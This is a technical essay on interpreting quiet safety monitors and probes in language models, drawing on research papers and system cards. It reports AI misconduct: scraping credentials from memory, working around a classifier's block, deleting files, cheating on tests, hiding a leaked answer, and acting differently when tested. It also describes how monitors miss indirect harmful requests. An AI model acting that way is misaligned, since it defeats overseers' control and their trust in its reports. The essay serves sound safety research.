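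The two designs still show why an observer needs to know how a monitor is connected. If the module that predicts the agent's future state went silent, the policy head would lose none of its direct inputs in the original design, but half of its inputs in the redesigned agent.

### Evidence from larger models

Xie's agent has about 37,400 parameters, while the language models in this field usually have billions. The experiment shows that training can leave a monitoring module without influence, but not how often this happens in language models. Xie also added the modules by hand, whereas a language model develops most of its internal signals while learning to predict text and answer requests. Signals that develop this way may be more likely to affect the model's behaviour.

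At least one kind of self-monitoring seems to affect what a large model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a direction from the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then steered the model along it on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

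Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain itself. The questions were also about facts rather than danger.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a signal of danger that a model often failed to act on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 short medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) by a simple keyword count and 105 (73%) by a more lenient one. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

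That AUC partly reflects how Basu and colleagues assembled the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether a case was written by a physician or was a real patient message would have an AUC of about 0.83. But the probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, making 15 errors. Even if all 15 were among the 200 cases that physicians wrote, it classified the other 185 correctly, so it was using more than the source of each case.

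By the same count, the probe detected at least 24 hazards that the model missed, because the model missed 39 by the lenient measure and the probe made only 15 errors in total. In those 24 or more cases, the danger signal was active but did not produce safe behaviour, and a quiet signal would probably have made no difference.

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the signal. They took the 20 sparse autoencoder features most strongly associated with hazards and set them to their average level in cases the model had flagged correctly. No verdict changed, even at twice that level. They suggest that later layers compensated, but setting random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to reveal any influence. They also computed a direction from the difference in activations between the hazards the model had flagged and those it had missed. Adding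 this direction at high strength corrected 19 of 79 misses but reversed 4 of 65 correct detections.

### Present, sufficient and necessary signals

These experiments tested different properties of a signal. A signal is present if a classifier can read it from the activations, sufficient if adding it changes the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. For example, opening a manual sprinkler valve may be sufficient to put out a fire, but it is not necessary if heat opens the sprinklers anyway. A quiet monitor means that the safety function has been lost only if the signal was necessary.

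A probe's accuracy shows at most that a signal is present, and sometimes not even that. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent that had an AUC of 1.0. When the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts, the AUC fell below 0.10, which is far worse than chance and means the probes ranked most harmless prompts above malicious ones. They had apparently learned to recognise certain words, so they could go quiet because a user chose different ones.

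A probe's accuracy also does not show how much a model depends on the signal. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical and other properties from the representations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

Even a signal that a model uses may affect only one part of its behaviour. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that steering a model along one direction changes whether it treats a request as harmful. Steering along a refusal direction may leave that judgement unchanged. A monitor that reads only one of these directions can therefore miss a change in the other.

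Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, and the best direction for steering is often not the best one for detection. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using either logistic regression or the difference between the average activations of two classes. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

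A failed attempt at steering does not prove that a signal has no influence. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's direction at a single layer changed the activations there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

### The necessity check

Researchers often validate a probe by showing that it detects a behaviour and that its direction steers it. Neither test shows that the model needs the direction. An independent researcher therefore added a third test in 2026, which removes the direction from the activations at every token:

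h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here h is the original list of activations and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. After the removal, a probe along d gives the same reading for every prompt. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the model was using something along that direction. The researcher calls this a necessity check.

The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy, again using directions from logistic regression and from the difference of means. The researcher reports that every direction could steer its behaviour and detect it with an AUC of at least 0.91, but the results also list an AUC of 0.49 for one Mistral direction. Removing the directions had much less consistent effects.

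| Model and behaviour | Difference-of-means direction removed | Logistic-regression direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 percentage points | Fewer refusals |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed the check | Failed the check in three of four saved versions |

The researcher attributes the failures of the difference-of-means directions to confounded class averages. Harmful and harmless prompts may differ in formality or length as well as in danger, and the difference between their averages then mixes all of these.

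Suppose one activation represents danger and another represents informal wording, and harmful prompts average 1 higher than harmless ones on the first and 3 higher on the second. A probe that uses the difference of means, (1, 3), mostly measures wording. If a harmful request in neutral wording has activations (1, 0), removing the probe's direction leaves (0.9, −0.3). The probe then reads zero, but the model keeps 90% of the danger signal and may well refuse.

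In the same example, a harmful request with the average wording has activations (1, 3). Removing the direction leaves (0, 0), so the danger signal disappears as well. Confounding can therefore explain the surviving behaviour mainly when the test prompts are worded differently from those used to find the direction.

The researcher then corrected the Gemma direction for the largest source of variation within each class. Removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas removing the original had raised them by 3, which supports the explanation.

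The evidence is preliminary. The researcher posted it on a forum without peer review, and it covers only four model families and two behaviours. The rule for deciding when to correct a direction relies on a threshold that the researcher chose using the same data. Self-repair could also restore a removed signal in later layers, so a model might depend on a direction and still behave the same when it is removed.

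### Removing a direction or removing the information

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises the more basic objection that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information in the model. Suppose the activations contain the same signal twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe is silent, but both a new probe and the model can still read the second copy.

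Jiang tested this on small networks that performed formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s so far. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a new probe regained the original accuracy in almost every case. On this task and a similar one about the order of operations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy after the removal, so the signal had seemed unnecessary.

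Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until probes performed at chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of network and task, this reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by between 78% and 98%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks had depended on the information, even though they could work without any single direction that carried it.

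In one clear exception, Jiang removed 23 directions in one training run, and the network still performed the task perfectly well even though a new probe was close to chance. The network did not need the signal at that layer, although it had been present there. Removing a direction can also harm performance without erasing the information. On a task about nested brackets, one network lost about a third of its accuracy this way, although a new probe could still read the depth of the brackets perfectly.

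Jiang's networks were far smaller than the leading language models, none of the tasks involved safety, and the method removes only information that a linear probe can read. But the sycophancy results for Llama-3 fit the same pattern. Removing the logistic-regression direction had no effect, which on its own would have suggested that the model did not use the signal, yet removing the difference-of-means direction made the model less sycophantic.

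When a probe goes quiet, the relevant removal test depends on whether a new probe can still detect the danger signal in the updated model. If one can, only the old direction has gone quiet, and removing that direction from the original model shows roughly how much its loss matters. If none can, the comparable test is to remove all the directions that carried the signal from the original model.

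## Signals whose effect changes with strength and with training

Some signals have one effect when they are weak and a different one when they are strong, but removal tests treat a direction as having a single effect that is either present or absent. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic examined the internals of early versions while they took overly aggressive actions, which it believes are rarer and milder in the final version.

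### Weak and strong amplification of one feature

In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no signing credentials, and the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

A sparse autoencoder feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during the session. It peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the other program's memory, but the model went ahead anyway.

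Anthropic tested the feature's effect by adding its direction to the model's activations at every token, or subtracting it, and having the model continue the session many times at each strength.

| Steering along the feature | Typical change in the credential session |
|---|---|
| Subtracted | The model did not consider searching the program's memory and pursued the task by ordinary means |
| Added at moderate strength | The model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused |

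Adding the feature and subtracting it both made the search for credentials less common. The feature therefore doesn't seem to simply suppress the search or simply drive it, since either role predicts that one of the interventions would make the search more common. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic mentions these settings but does not show the results.

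Anthropic proposes that such features represent both a transgression and disapproval of it. Weak amplification would make the idea of the transgression more salient and the action more likely. Strong amplification would also engage a mechanism for guilt or refusal, which overrides the idea. As evidence, Anthropic compared the feature with its emotion vectors, which are directions computed from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, agitated emotions, and the closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

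The similarity is weak, however. The top three vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Anthropic also does not report tracing the proposed refusal mechanism. The feature is normally active on only some tokens, so steering at every token might instead make the whole task look dangerous, including the user's request. The model might then refuse for the same reason it refuses any harmful request.

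### Two meanings of a low reading

If Anthropic is right, a low reading from such a feature can mean that the model is not tempted or that it is not restrained. In an invented example, let a be the feature's activation. The idea of a forbidden shortcut pushes the model towards taking it with strength 3a, and disapproval pushes back with strength a²:

push towards the shortcut = 3a − a²

The model takes the shortcut if the push is greater than 2, which happens only when a is between 1 and 2.

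| Activation a | Idea, 3a | Disapproval, a² | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Ignores the shortcut |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Takes the shortcut |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | Refuses |

When the reading falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the restraint disappears and the model fails, but a further fall to 0.5 removes the temptation and ends the failure. An observer who knows only that the reading fell by 1 can't tell whether the model has become more or less safe.

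The meaning of a quiet reading also depends on the alarm threshold. Suppose the model works on 1,000 tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut. In 800 of them the activation is below 1, in 50 it is between 1 and 2, and in 150 it is above 2. The model takes the shortcut only in the 50 tasks where the activation is between 1 and 2, so it fails 5% of the time. An alarm set at 2 is quiet on 850 tasks, including all 50 failures, so a quiet reading raises the probability of failure slightly, to 5.9%. An alarm set at 1 is quiet on 800 tasks, none of which are failures, so a quiet reading rules out failure.

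When Anthropic screened samples of the model's training transcripts, it flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. With a feature like the one in the example, this high threshold would flag refusals and miss the shortcuts.

Real features do not always follow the example. The screening also found episodes in which the feature was strongly active and the model still went ahead. In one, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them.

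A model can also represent a violation without disapproving of it. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions flag to a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the flag later. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, which sometimes invents details. It described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check but did not show that the model considered the evasion wrong.

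### Emotion signals before and after misconduct

Anthropic found that a model's distress signals fell before it did something destructive, rather than rising as one might expect. It studied real coding sessions in which the model had, for example, deleted files without permission or overwritten another developer's work. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there while steering it with emotion vectors.

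Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Without steering, the moments before destructive actions also had stronger positive emotion signals and weaker negative ones than similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and consider the risks, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate.

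For these actions, a quiet frustration signal is a mild warning. The strength of that warning is unknown because Anthropic reports average differences rather than how often the signal was quiet before destructive actions and before harmless ones.

In the reward hacking case, signals of desperation built up as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped once it had cheated on the test. An observer who measured the signals only at the end would find them quiet because the model had already cheated.

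### Effects that change during post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. To see how it changed misconduct, Anthropic collected transcripts of post-trained models misbehaving, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's instructions increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

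Anthropic then looked for internal changes that could explain these shifts, with little success. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Anthropic also struggled to find a clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activity.

A simple model shows why this matters for a quiet readout. Suppose a feature's contribution to a behaviour is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit:

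contribution = activation × effect per unit

A feature with an activation of 2 and an effect of −1 per unit of activation lowers the tendency to misbehave by 2. If training halves the activation and doubles the effect per unit, the monitor's reading drops by half, but the feature still lowers the tendency by 2. If training leaves the activation at 2 but weakens the effect to −0.5 per unit, the reading stays the same, but the feature lowers the tendency by only 1.

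Unlike a stale probe, the readout may still measure the feature accurately, but the observer's knowledge of what the feature does is out of date. Refitting the probe would not help. The engineer needs to steer or ablate the feature again in the updated model to find its current effect.

Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. If many features have effects that rise and then fall with steering strength, a single steering result per feature would also be a poor basis for measuring correlation. Post-training changes a model far more than a routine update does, so features may keep their effects better after a small round of fine-tuning.

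The behavioural comparison has its own weakness. The transcripts may have contained subtle signs of misconduct before the cut, which could have led the base model to continue in the same way. In some cases Anthropic explained a behaviour more directly, by searching the training data for telltale phrases or commands and finding examples that had reinforced it.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

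A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. If so, a quiet signal of test awareness could accompany worse behaviour, even though the signal does not represent danger. In Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI investigator tries to provoke misconduct, the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so. It did so in about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding sessions inside the company.

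Anthropic tested whether this awareness affected behaviour by taking an earlier version of the model and suppressing three directions that represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it also suppressed directions computed from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

Steering modestly increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model cooperate more with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions from operators. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. The steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

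Later tests only partly reproduce this result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a similar experiment on 200 audit scenarios with weaker steering. Only one direction, the one for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced spoken awareness and increased misconduct. Some of the irrelevant directions increased misconduct by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than making it less aware of the test.

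In the transcripts that changed most, the model's written reasoning often identified a concern, but its answer ignored or omitted it. Anthropic suggests that the model's awareness of being tested may matter more for acting on concerns than for noticing them. If so, a monitor that detected only the concern would stay active while the safety function failed.

The result on deception was less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released between these two models. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a review of the card's draft alignment section that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to write. The review raised the concern that suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in recent earlier models. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic had not fully resolved the matter before release. The limited effect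 on deception in Mythos Preview therefore may not hold for other models.

Measurements of this awareness may also be unreliable. Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5 using probes, verbal descriptions of activations and direct questions to the model, and found that the results correlated only weakly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

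There is even less evidence for features with two roles. The sections on model internals in the Mythos 5 card do not repeat the experiment on the "unsafe and risky code" feature. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used verbal descriptions of activations from an early snapshot and reported no steering in its section on model internals. The original finding comes from early versions of one model, studied by the company that built it. It does not appear to have been independently replicated, and outside researchers would need access to the model's activations to try.

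### Innocence inferred from silence

Anthropic also used silence as evidence about what the model intended. In one session, the model had instructions to solve a task without reading certain database records, which held the answer. While trying to fix a separate bug, it later wrote an overly broad query that revealed the answer. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval so that the answer would not look suspicious.

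Anthropic observed no concerning features when the model wrote the query and took this to suggest that the overly broad search was an accident. This reverse inference from inactivity is strong only if concerning features would usually have been active during a deliberate search.

Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared, which gives the inference some support because it shows that their readouts were working in this model and this session. But a feature that detects the use of an answer already on the screen may miss planning to obtain that answer.

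Other evidence from the session is mixed. A verbal description of the activations after the leak included the phrase "I accidentally saw the answer", which fits an accident. However, when the model argued in its reasoning that its actions were unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model saw its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But the excuse may have been for using the answer rather than for making the query, so this evidence does not settle the matter either.

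Anthropic interpreted the lack of an active feature differently in another case. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and it deleted a test file that its fix had broken. Verbal descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that its autoencoder lacked the relevant feature. In the earlier case, the autoencoder could equally have lacked a feature for planning a disguised search, but Anthropic reports no second readout, such as these descriptions, for the moment when the model wrote the query.

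The strength of the inference depends on how often the features stay quiet during a deliberate search, which nobody has measured. Suppose they stay quiet in 95% of accidental searches, and that a search is equally likely beforehand to be accidental or deliberate.

| Deliberate searches in which the features are quiet | Likelihood ratio in favour of an accident | Probability of an accident after a quiet reading |
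|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 70% | 1.36 | 58% |

Anthropic could estimate this number by instructing the model to obtain forbidden records through queries disguised as debugging, and recording which features were active as it wrote the queries. Anthropic would also need a matching set of accidental searches and a list of "concerning" features chosen in advance, since it is easy to decide afterwards that an active feature was harmless. The test would be imperfect because acting on an instruction may look different inside the model from acting on its own initiative.

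A behavioural experiment would avoid that difficulty. Anthropic could restart the session many times from just before the query, telling the model in some runs that the forbidden records contain the answer and in others that they contain nothing useful. If the query is too broad equally often in both cases, the model is probably not widening it to find the answer. If the query is too broad mainly when the model is told that the records contain the answer, the search was probably not an accident, even if every concerning feature is quiet.

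## When silence does mean failure

In some experiments, a safety signal went quiet and the model started answering harmful requests. The researchers knew that every prompt was dangerous, and they measured the model's behaviour as well as its activations. In the most convincing cases, they also changed the signal and saw refusals return.

### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, 2025) tracked a refusal signal through this reasoning token by token. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to harmless ones. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They call the probe's output, a probability between 0 and 1, the refusal score.

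In models that often answered harmful requests, the score climbed during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. In safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all at this point, and in some it rose.

A monitor that averages the score over the reasoning could easily miss such a drop. If the score is 0.9 for the first 995 tokens and 0.1 for the last five, the average is still 0.896, so the monitor would show a strong refusal signal even though the model is about to comply.

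To find the cause, Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the point of the drop. This estimates the head's direct effect on the refusal score. Most heads had little effect or raised the score, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Yin and colleagues call these "refusal suppression heads".

Yin and colleagues then switched off the heads that lowered the score most. Before this, two of the distilled DeepSeek models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. With 3% of the heads switched off, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but they did not test the models' answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

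Here, it is sound to infer a failure from the low score for three reasons. The probe had given high scores on the same prompt moments earlier, so it could still respond in that model. The score dropped only on harmful prompts, even though harmless ones end with the same closing tokens. The intervention also changed what the models wrote, which a broken probe could not explain.

It is less certain that the models had "intended" to refuse, as Yin and colleagues put it. Their examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and their examples of normal answers from harmless chats, so the probe may partly measure how harmful a request is. High scores during the reasoning would then show only that the model had recognised the danger. The behavioural result is also limited because Yin and colleagues treat every harmless response as a refusal, so garbled output from a damaged model would count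 as an improvement.

Two other results make that explanation less likely. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once, the refusal score dropped less and the models refused more often. They also fine-tuned the same two DeepSeek models on 700 safety examples, chosen because the refusal score dropped most on them. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 5% and 3%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most one percentage point.

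### Drift of the refusal direction

The drop in the refusal score happens within a single response. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal more permanently. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) linked this loss to a change in the refusal direction in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned three chat models, with no harmful intent, on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues. At intervals, they recomputed the refusal direction from each model's average activations on malicious and benign instructions and compared it with the original.

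The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. It always drifted strongly in the layers nearest the output. Du and colleagues recomputed the direction each time, so they measured a change in the model rather than the failure of an old probe.

To test whether the drift contributed to the loss of safety, they added a penalty to the training objective:

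total loss = task loss + α × |z − z₀|

Here z is the projection of the model's activations onto the original refusal direction, z₀ is the same projection before training, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every layer and every token that the model learns to produce. One version used a mild penalty throughout training, while another used a strong penalty at first and then none. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, four of which used jailbreaks.

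| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

The strong early penalty prevented between half and three quarters of the increase in successful attacks. The models gained as much on the reasoning task as they did without it, so the penalty did not work by blocking learning in general. On Llama 2, the 1,000 safety examples without any penalty left attack success at 35%, so the penalty did more than the extra data. Counting refusal phrases can misjudge individual answers, but ratings by GPT-4o showed much the same pattern.

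Limiting drift therefore preserved some safety, which is better evidence than a correlation that drift contributes to the loss. But a penalty on activations may also limit other changes that weaken refusal. Even the strong penalty left all three models considerably less safe than before.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. They measured how strongly harmful prompts activated a small set of refusal directions taken from the original model, and this activation fell steadily as attack success rose. The fall could have meant only that the original directions were out of date, but new refusal directions computed from the altered model had also moved. Penalising changes along the original directions during fine-tuning kept attack success close to that of the original model.

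An engineer who knows that a model has trained on harmful examples already has good reason to suspect a failure. Failure is then the probable explanation of a quiet reading, even if such a reading is only modestly more likely when the safety function has failed than when it works.

Drift can also accompany a large gain in safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. In other runs they used the same examples only to keep the model's token scores close to those of the original. The table shows the averages for Mistral-7B over three task orders.

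| Training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52% | 13% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 70% | 4% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 0.72 | 1% | 66% |
| Tasks and original token scores | 0.98 | 47% | 18% |

The refusal direction turned by almost the same amount in the least safe version, which was trained only on tasks, and in the safest, which was also trained on safety examples. The refusal signal, measured as the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, weakened by 28% in the first and 16% in the second. An observer who treated a weaker signal as a sign of failure would have been right about the first version and wrong about the second, although the second also refused far too many harmless requests.

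Training Llama-3-8B on safety examples changed which parts of the model produced refusals. Removing the trained model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. Refusals no longer depended much on the signal an engineer would have been monitoring.

These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because both studies found drift and lost safety together when the training data taught no refusals. Drift indicates that training has changed how a model refuses, but whether the model then refuses more or less depends on the data. Training on refusals does not always make a readout stale, since Duan's monitor for unsafe requests stayed fairly stable.

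A model can also stop refusing while a safety signal stays active. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested versions of Gemma-2-9B by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and checking whether the model would stop and refuse. In one version trained specifically for this situation, 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the supplied text was 100 tokens long. Probes could still detect a strong safety signal in models that had stopped refusing, so an engineer who relied on that signal going quiet would miss the failure.

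Normal behaviour alone cannot show whether the safety function has failed either. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models whose outward behaviour stays safe while their internal state does not, and a fixed probe also missed the difference.

### A training probe with nothing to detect

Some methods try to keep a model safe by using an internal signal to guide fine-tuning. If the signal is silent, that guidance may be missing, even when the silence has an innocent cause. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports this problem with safety-aware probing (SAP).

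According to the paper, SAP relies on a probe trained on harmful examples, and this probe never activates when the fine-tuning data is harmless. This is correct behavior, since the data contains no danger. SAP still disturbs the model's activations during training, but in arbitrary directions. Training on harmless data can still damage refusal, and SAP then has no signal to help prevent it.

The results are mixed. After fine-tuning on medical data, 21.5% of attacks succeeded with SAP and 14% without any protection. After fine-tuning on financial data, 73.5% succeeded with SAP and 81% without. The average was 47.5% both with and without SAP. This is roughly what one would expect if SAP had no useful guidance, but two comparisons are too few to establish that.

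In the paper that introduced SAP, *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "probe" to mean vectors added to the model's activations, rather than a classifier that fires on dangerous inputs. They compute these vectors from pairs of safe and harmful responses, so the method has guidance even if the fine-tuning data is harmless. They report an average harmfulness score across three models of 23.1% with SAP, 37.4% with standard fine-tuning and 32.5% before any fine-tuning.

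The two papers may have tested SAP with different safety data, which would explain the conflict. An engineer can check for the problem by recording, during training, whether the signal varies with the data and whether the resulting changes point in a consistent direction. If the signal is flat, the engineer has reason to distrust the protection even before testing the finished model.

### Monitors and models that miss the same requests

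A company that adds a monitor to a model hopes that each will catch harmful requests that the other misses. Suppose the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 10%. If the errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get an answer without an alarm. If both fail on the same requests, 10% do, and the monitor adds no protection.

Karne found that the errors of the linear probe and Gemma-4-31B-IT overlap considerably. Of the 647 indirectly worded requests, there were about 269 that the model answered and the probe missed. If the two had erred independently, there would have been about 194.

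Karne tested seven monitors on each request at three levels of directness. The model refused 344 of the requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful, so most were real failures of the safety function. The table shows how many of the 344 each monitor missed, with every threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The last two columns cover all 647 requests in indirect wording.

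| Monitor | What it reads | Missed out of 344 | Caught among refused requests | Caught among answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 153 | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Text | 177 | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 245 | 55% | 26% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 259 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 261 | 66% | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 270 | 67% | 21% |
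| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 321 | 26% | 4% |

The three monitors that read activations caught more of the refused requests than any text monitor. They did much worse on the answered requests, where only Llama Guard 3 caught fewer. A company that judged the monitors by the refused requests would have preferred the attention probe, although it missed 106 more of the 344 answered requests than gpt-oss-safeguard did.

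The monitor and the model seem to make the same errors because they rely on the same signal. The model's internal harm signal for the 344 requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between their bluntest form and the form that the model answered, although their purpose was the same. The refusal signal fell too. A monitor built on the model's recognition of harm will therefore tend to stay quiet on requests that the model fails to recognise as harmful.

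A quiet monitor is least reassuring when the model answers a harmful request, because no other safeguard remains. A missed alarm does little harm if the model refuses anyway. Lowering the alarm threshold helps only partly. Even when Karne allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts, the model's harm signal stayed below the threshold for half of the indirect requests it answered, compared with 14% of those it refused.

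Adding more monitors did not solve the problem either. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The best pair reduced missed requests from 153 to 108, but it also raised false alarms to 1.8%. At that false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. All seven monitors together, held to 1% false alarms, missed 184, which was worse than the best one alone.

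A fall in alarms can be a bad sign even if nobody has changed the model or the monitor. On the bluntest requests, the linear probe fired 94% of the time and the model answered 2%. On the indirect ones, the probe fired 43% of the time and the model answered 53%. If users moved from blunt to indirect wording, harmful requests would set off fewer than half as many alarms, while the model would answer far more of them. An engineer who saw only the alarms might conclude that misuse had declined.

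Karne's main results also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, but all the requests were single messages in English. Further training can reduce the overlap, at least for text monitors. After training on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. But it also raised false alarms on 9% of harmless prompts that contain violent or otherwise alarming words, up from 0.4%. Karne did not retrain the monitors that read activations, so it is unknown whether they would improve as much.

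## Tests that tell the explanations apart

An engineer who finds a component quiet can usually narrow down the cause with six kinds of test. The table lists them roughly in order of the effort they require, along with results that would rule out an explanation.

| Test | Result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Count the demands | Many demands occurred while the component was quiet | There was no danger to respond to |
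| Give a positive control | The monitor responds | The readout no longer works for this kind of danger |
| Refit the readout | A new probe finds the signal | The model has lost the signal |
| Ablate the component in the earlier model | Behaviour becomes unsafe | The component had no influence, or other parts could fully replace it |
| Steer the component in the current model | The effect is the same as before | The component's role has changed |
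| Test outward behaviour | No unsafe responses to many varied demands | The safety function often fails on such demands |

### Counting demands

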